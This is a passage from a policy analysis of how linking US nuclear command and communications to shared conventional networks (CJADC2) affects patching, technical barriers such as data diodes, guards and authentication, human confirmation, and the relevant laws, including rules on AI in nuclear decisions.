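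The NSA case resembles NC3 in one respect: the network was internal and carried classified information. Its operators still had to patch its software. The agency also makes the codes that authenticate nuclear orders, but nobody has reported that the outage interfered with that work or with any other part of NC3.

### How flaws found by AI change patching

AI is finding flaws in old, widely used software, and technicians have to decide how quickly to fix each one. In November the security startup Calif said it had used AI to help find a bug in Java, a common programming language. Oracle, which owns Java, issued a fix, and US cyber authorities urged organizations to install it.

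A published fix also helps attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who has not updated. Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to do this. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, said AI was not quite as good at creating patches as at exploiting the flaws.

Organizations therefore have less time to test a fix before installing it. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) links some of the November failures to this rush. Former security officials interviewed for *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that pressure to patch quickly can cause more downtime.

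Some invented numbers show how the choice changes. Suppose a patch has a 2 percent chance of breaking an important system if technicians install it immediately, and a 0.2 percent chance if they test it for a month first. The flaw stays open during that month, so waiting also risks an intrusion. In the table, a broken system and an intrusion count as equally bad.

| Network (illustrative) | Chance of intrusion each day | Risk if technicians patch at once | Risk if they test for 30 days |
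|---|---|---|---|
| Connected, with slower attackers | 0.03% | 2% | About 1.1% |
| Connected, with attackers using AI | 0.3% | 2% | About 9% |
| Isolated, with attackers using AI | 0.01% | 2% | About 0.5% |

Testing a patch for a month is still the safer choice on the isolated network, because an attacker who understands the flaw also has to find a way in. It was also the safer choice on the connected network until attackers became faster.

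Nuclear forces need this extra time. Borja writes that the Air Force plans missile maintenance weeks to months ahead. Taking a missile out of service may mean giving its target to another, and the request goes up to STRATCOM. The missiles' old, specialized equipment has rarely needed urgent updates, but its replacements will probably contain more commercial parts, which suppliers update often.

Isolated networks can still be infected, so isolation does not justify delaying patches indefinitely. In 2008 a computer worm got onto secret and top-secret Pentagon networks, probably through an infected USB drive, and the Pentagon banned USB drives for over a year. Old flaws can also do great damage if left unpatched. In 2017 the WannaCry attack crippled parts of Britain's National Health Service by infecting computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had already released.

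If officials connect a nuclear system to CJADC2, its risks could move from the last row of the table toward the one above it. Its engineers would then need to install patches about as quickly as engineers do on the conventional network. Certifying a change for nuclear use may take much longer, in which case they would have to choose between running software with a known flaw, installing an uncertified patch, and disconnecting the system until the patch is certified.

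## Technical barriers and laws that protect nuclear functions

While engineers wait for a certified patch, they can limit what reaches a nuclear system from a shared network. They can restrict the direction of data flow, inspect each message, verify its sender, reserve capacity for it, keep a separate link, or have a person confirm the message before anyone acts on it. Officials have not disclosed which of these barriers protect any particular NC3 connection, but how they generally work is well known.

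### How the barriers work

A one-way link, or data diode, is typically an optical fiber with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software can send data back through it. If NORAD sent missile tracks to CJADC2 this way, conventional commanders would get the tracks, but an intruder on their network could not reach NORAD through the link.

Nuclear planners also need data from the conventional side, such as the positions of tankers. A one-way link into the nuclear network keeps secrets from leaking out, but it admits whatever the sender transmits, including false data and malicious code. The receiver also cannot request missing packets, so the sender has to transmit extra copies or error-correcting codes. If engineers add a second link for replies, the pair may amount to an ordinary two-way connection.

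A cross-domain guard inspects messages passing between networks of different classification or trust. Suppose a guard accepts only tanker reports with four fields: aircraft number, position, fuel and time. It would reject a report with a program attached, a latitude of 95 degrees, or more fuel than the tanker can hold. But it would accept a report of 90,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker carrying only 20,000. Guards are much weaker against errors in video, free text and AI-written summaries, which have no short list of permitted values.

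Strict rules can also reject accurate warnings. A rule that rejected any count above 1,000 missiles would have stopped the false count of 9,000 that appeared in Maryland in May 1980, but it might also have rejected the report of a real mass attack. It would not have stopped the false report of two missiles that appeared at SAC on June 3.

Message authentication often relies on a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender's equipment combines the key with the message to compute a short tag, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed a character, the tags will almost certainly differ. With a 128-bit tag, a forger without the key has one chance in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, of guessing correctly. The message also needs a time or serial number, or an intruder could record a genuine one and send it again later. (An ordinary error check has no secret key, so an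 intruder who alters the message can compute a matching number.)

A valid tag proves that the message came from someone with the key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. If a radar's software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, its report will still have a valid tag.

On a crowded link, routers can send nuclear messages first, or engineers can reserve capacity that conventional users may not use. If a link carries 10 million bits per second and conventional users try to send 50 million, a 1,200-bit Emergency Action Message would occupy the link for about a ten-thousandth of a second, so giving it priority would barely delay other traffic. Priority also helps if jamming leaves only a hundredth of the capacity, but not if the link fails completely. Routers must also authenticate the priority label, or an intruder could label all his traffic as nuclear.

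A separate backup link needs its own power, software and time source, since two radios from different manufacturers may both depend on GPS for timing.

### A corrupted feed and a lost link

Suppose a warning center receives tracks from a regional air-defense radar over CJADC2. An intruder alters the software at the radar's processing station so that it reports 12 cruise missiles flying toward a bomber base. In a separate incident, a faulty update disables every router between the command center and that base just as the president gives an order.

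| Barrier | Twelve false missiles | Disabled routers |
|---|---|---|
| One-way link into the center | Admits the report | Does not help |
| Cross-domain guard | Accepts the report, because the format and speeds are plausible | Does not help |
| Authentication | Confirms that the report came from the station | Does not deliver the order, but lets crews trust a copy that arrives by another route |
| Priority | Delivers the false report sooner | Does not help |
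| Separate link | Shows officers another sensor's readings, with no missiles | Delivers a short order by radio |
| Human confirmation | Can catch the error if officers check the other readings | Lets staff notice the silence and try another route |

Authentication would have caught the false missiles if the intruder had changed the report after it left the station. Engineers can therefore detect more tampering by computing the authentication tag as close to the sensor as possible, before other software handles the data.

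If the intruder also sent the bomber crews a forged order, the crews could reject it because its codes would not match. But they would still be waiting for the genuine order, and the warning center's screens would still show 12 false missiles.

Separate links help protect both nuclear orders and warning data, but each needs a different link. A very low frequency transmitter can send an order to a bomber, but it does not carry radar readings to the warning center. If a backup system is designed only to deliver orders, the president still depends on shared data when deciding whether to give one.

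### What human confirmation adds

General Cotton promised in 2025, when he led STRATCOM, that the United States would keep a human "in the loop". According to Hays, Cotton applied this to "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order. It could cover an analyst who checks whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, or an officer who assesses a warning. Cotton's statement did not list the actions he considered critical, and a commander's testimony does not bind later commanders as a law would.

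A person adds little protection if his only information comes from the software. Suppose a warning has a 5 percent chance of being real. If an officer sees only the shared display, real and false warnings look the same to him and he confirms 95 percent of each, so a warning he has confirmed still has a 5 percent chance of being real.

If the officer also receives data directly from another sensor, he might confirm 95 percent of real warnings but only 5 percent of false ones. His confirmation would then multiply the odds that a warning is real by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, raising the probability from 5 to 50 percent. (These numbers are invented.) He is then a useful check because his evidence did not pass through the shared software.

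The officer also needs time and permission to disagree. SAC's duty officer lacked that permission in June 1980, when his orders required an alert whatever he thought of the warning. A president with less than ten minutes to decide cannot check the data behind a display and depends on staff to have done so. Their judgment depends on the data they received.

### Nuclear surety and frequent updates

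Hays describes nuclear surety as the government's approach to keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, with "no margin for error". The Department of Defense's surety standards concern the weapons themselves and call for measures to prevent accidental nuclear explosions, unauthorized or inadvertent launches, and theft. A shared network could therefore cause a disaster without violating any of those standards if it falsely reported incoming missiles and the president responded with an authorized launch order.

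Certification covers more of the command chain. Engineers normally certify a particular version of a system and have to examine later changes, which fits poorly with a data fabric whose users constantly want new features. If programmers update the conventional software every two weeks and nuclear certification takes nine months, they will release about 19 more versions before engineers certify the first. Cortino and Murphy write that internet-like networks already make it harder to meet the requirement that NC3 work under attack, because the military may not have tested them in all the conditions they would face.

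One approach is to certify a small piece of nuclear software and keep the format of its input data constant. Programmers working on conventional systems can then change their own software as often as they like, provided they keep sending a tanker report with the same four fields.

However, a data field's meaning can change while its format stays the same. For example, a software update could let an AI model estimate a tanker's fuel when the crew has not reported it. The "fuel" field, which used to contain a gauge reading, would then sometimes contain an estimate. The guard would accept the estimate, and the certified program would treat it as a measurement. To prevent this, someone on the conventional side has to tell the nuclear engineers about any change in how the software produces a number.

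Automated testing could shorten certification, since a computer can run thousands of tests overnight. But CrowdStrike's tests did not catch the missing input that crashed millions of machines. Faster testing is most useful for planning tools that staff can do without for a day, and less suitable for the equipment that receives launch orders, which needs few new features.

### The yearly cyber assessment

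*Title 10—Armed Forces § 499* of the U.S. Code requires the heads of STRATCOM and Cyber Command to jointly assess the cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control at least once a year. According to FindLaw's copy of the law, current as of January 2024, they must judge whether the system could keep operating through a cyberattack by Russia, China or another threat. Each commander must also state his confidence that the nuclear deterrent would work against a "top tier cyber threat". Their report goes to Congress through an oversight council and the defense secretary.

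Two other senior officials must brief Congress every quarter on intrusions and suspicious incidents in NC3, including thefts of design information from contractors' networks. These requirements expire at the end of 2032.

The law requires officials to look for problems and report them, but it does not forbid any connection or require NC3 to pass a test. It may also leave a gap where networks are shared, because it defines an intrusion as an incident that compromises "a nuclear command, control, and communications system". If an intruder altered data on a conventional network and nuclear planners then used that data, officials could argue that the intrusion was outside NC3. The required assessment also concerns attacks, so it need not cover an accident like the 2010 missile-field outage.

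The first assessment worried lawmakers, according to Breaking Defense (2020), although STRATCOM and the Senate committee would not discuss its classified findings. Congress responded with a law, included in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 499a*, that required the defense secretary to submit by October 2021 a plan for carrying out the recommendations, with a schedule and resources.

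A later law in the same notes created a team of senior officers to improve the cyber defense of "systems and networks that support" the NC3 mission. This wording could include shared conventional networks. The team had to base its plans on "zero trust", the principle that a network should keep verifying every user and device. The team ends in October 2028 unless the secretary extends it.

STRATCOM must also report on its yearly nuclear exercise and any NC3 deficiencies it finds, and the defense secretary must send Congress the report unedited. If STRATCOM ran one of these exercises with CJADC2 switched off, congressional committees would learn whether nuclear command still worked.

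### Section 1638 and the bills that followed

Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, sets a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The policy mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The section imposes no penalty, test or reporting duty, and its "should" is weaker than the "shall" in the cyber assessment law.

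Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop section 1638, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section ensures final authorization stays under human control. This overstates the effect of a statement of policy. Encode correctly says that the policy leaves room for AI in early warning and strategic communications, since the section describes these uses as opportunities to improve security. An AI program that merged sensor data for the president would therefore be compatible with section 1638 unless it compromised a safeguard.

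President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act on December 18, 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists the act's notable nuclear provisions, and none concerns NC3 or AI. The list is selective, however, and smaller changes could appear in the act's separate subtitles on cybersecurity and AI, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes. The act did put a minimum of 400 deployed land-based missiles into permanent law, but none of the laws described here sets a minimum number of independent links to those missiles.

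The proposals for fiscal 2027 go further on launch decisions. In March 2026, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, proposed banning the use of AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a similar ban in June, covering any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". If enacted, the ban would bind the department, unlike section 1638.

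The committee did not adopt Senator Gillibrand's proposal to also ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting. That ban would have come closer to addressing the problem of shared analysis, because AI can influence a nuclear plan long before anyone decides to launch.

Other parts of the committee's text could help with shared data. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that covered systems work against enemies who adapt. The department would keep records of failures and near misses, and covered systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. If these rules apply to analysis software such as Maven as well as to autonomous weapons, they could make it easier to trace a false target to its source. The testing office may struggle with the extra work, since the administration has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds.

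None of this was law by mid-October. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill in July because of the war with Iran, and the House passed its own version by 216 to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On October 15, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's.

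These rules mostly leave officials free to send nuclear messages over shared transport or put nuclear planning data in a shared data fabric. The clearest limits concern suppliers. Section 1656 of the fiscal 2018 act bars the Department of Defense from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE as an essential part of nuclear command systems. LawAI notes that the fiscal 2026 act bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek. These bans keep some suspect products out of a shared network but do not limit how much nuclear command may depend on that network. Secret certification rules may set stricter limits.

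### From separation to selective sharing

Complete separation, which Senator Rounds assumed was the military's aim, would give nuclear forces their own sensors, links and software. It would block many routes by which problems in conventional networks can spread to nuclear ones. Richard objected to the cost. Separation would also deprive officers of extra message routes and sensor readings, and it would not prevent faults that begin inside the nuclear network, as one did in 2010.

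A cheaper form of separation would use separate computers and software but a common data format, as GAO advised NORAD in 1981. The department would have to pay a second group of programmers and keep enough of them who understood the nuclear version. A false report in the correct format could still get through.

Richard favored selective sharing, with stricter standards for part of nuclear command. The Department of Defense's "thin-line" is one such protected minimum. It costs less than duplicating everything, but the military has to maintain the older paths and crews have to practice with them.

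The best objection to a minimum system is that it may let the president give an order but leave him unable to judge whether he should. The thin-line connects him with his commanders, but if they have all seen the same false information, they will give him the same bad advice, even if the connection is secure. The protected minimum should therefore include readings from at least two kinds of sensor, sent through equipment and software that conventional users do not share. This would add to its cost, but it would still cost much less than a complete second network.

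Hays argues that nuclear surety must remain "non-negotiable" as NC3 is fitted to CJADC2, but leaves the design open. Few officials would dispute that priority, though they could still disagree over whether a particular satellite or planning tool meets the standard.

The House Armed Services Committee is more interested than its Senate counterpart in integrating conventional and nuclear capabilities. Its bill would make Air Force Global Strike Command a "National Center for Conventional-Nuclear Integration" that oversees this integration within the Air Force, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (H.R. 8800)* (2026). The Senate committee asked only for a briefing on whether this is feasible, according to the same organization's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026).

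A single center could track connections that separate programs now make one at a time. Global Strike Command operates both the bombers and the land-based missiles, so it knows what each needs. But its authority would cover only the Air Force, while STRATCOM is responsible for all of NC3. An integration office may also be reluctant to recommend keeping two systems separate. Congress could reduce that problem by requiring the center to list every nuclear function that depends on a conventional network and to show each year that each function still works with that network off.
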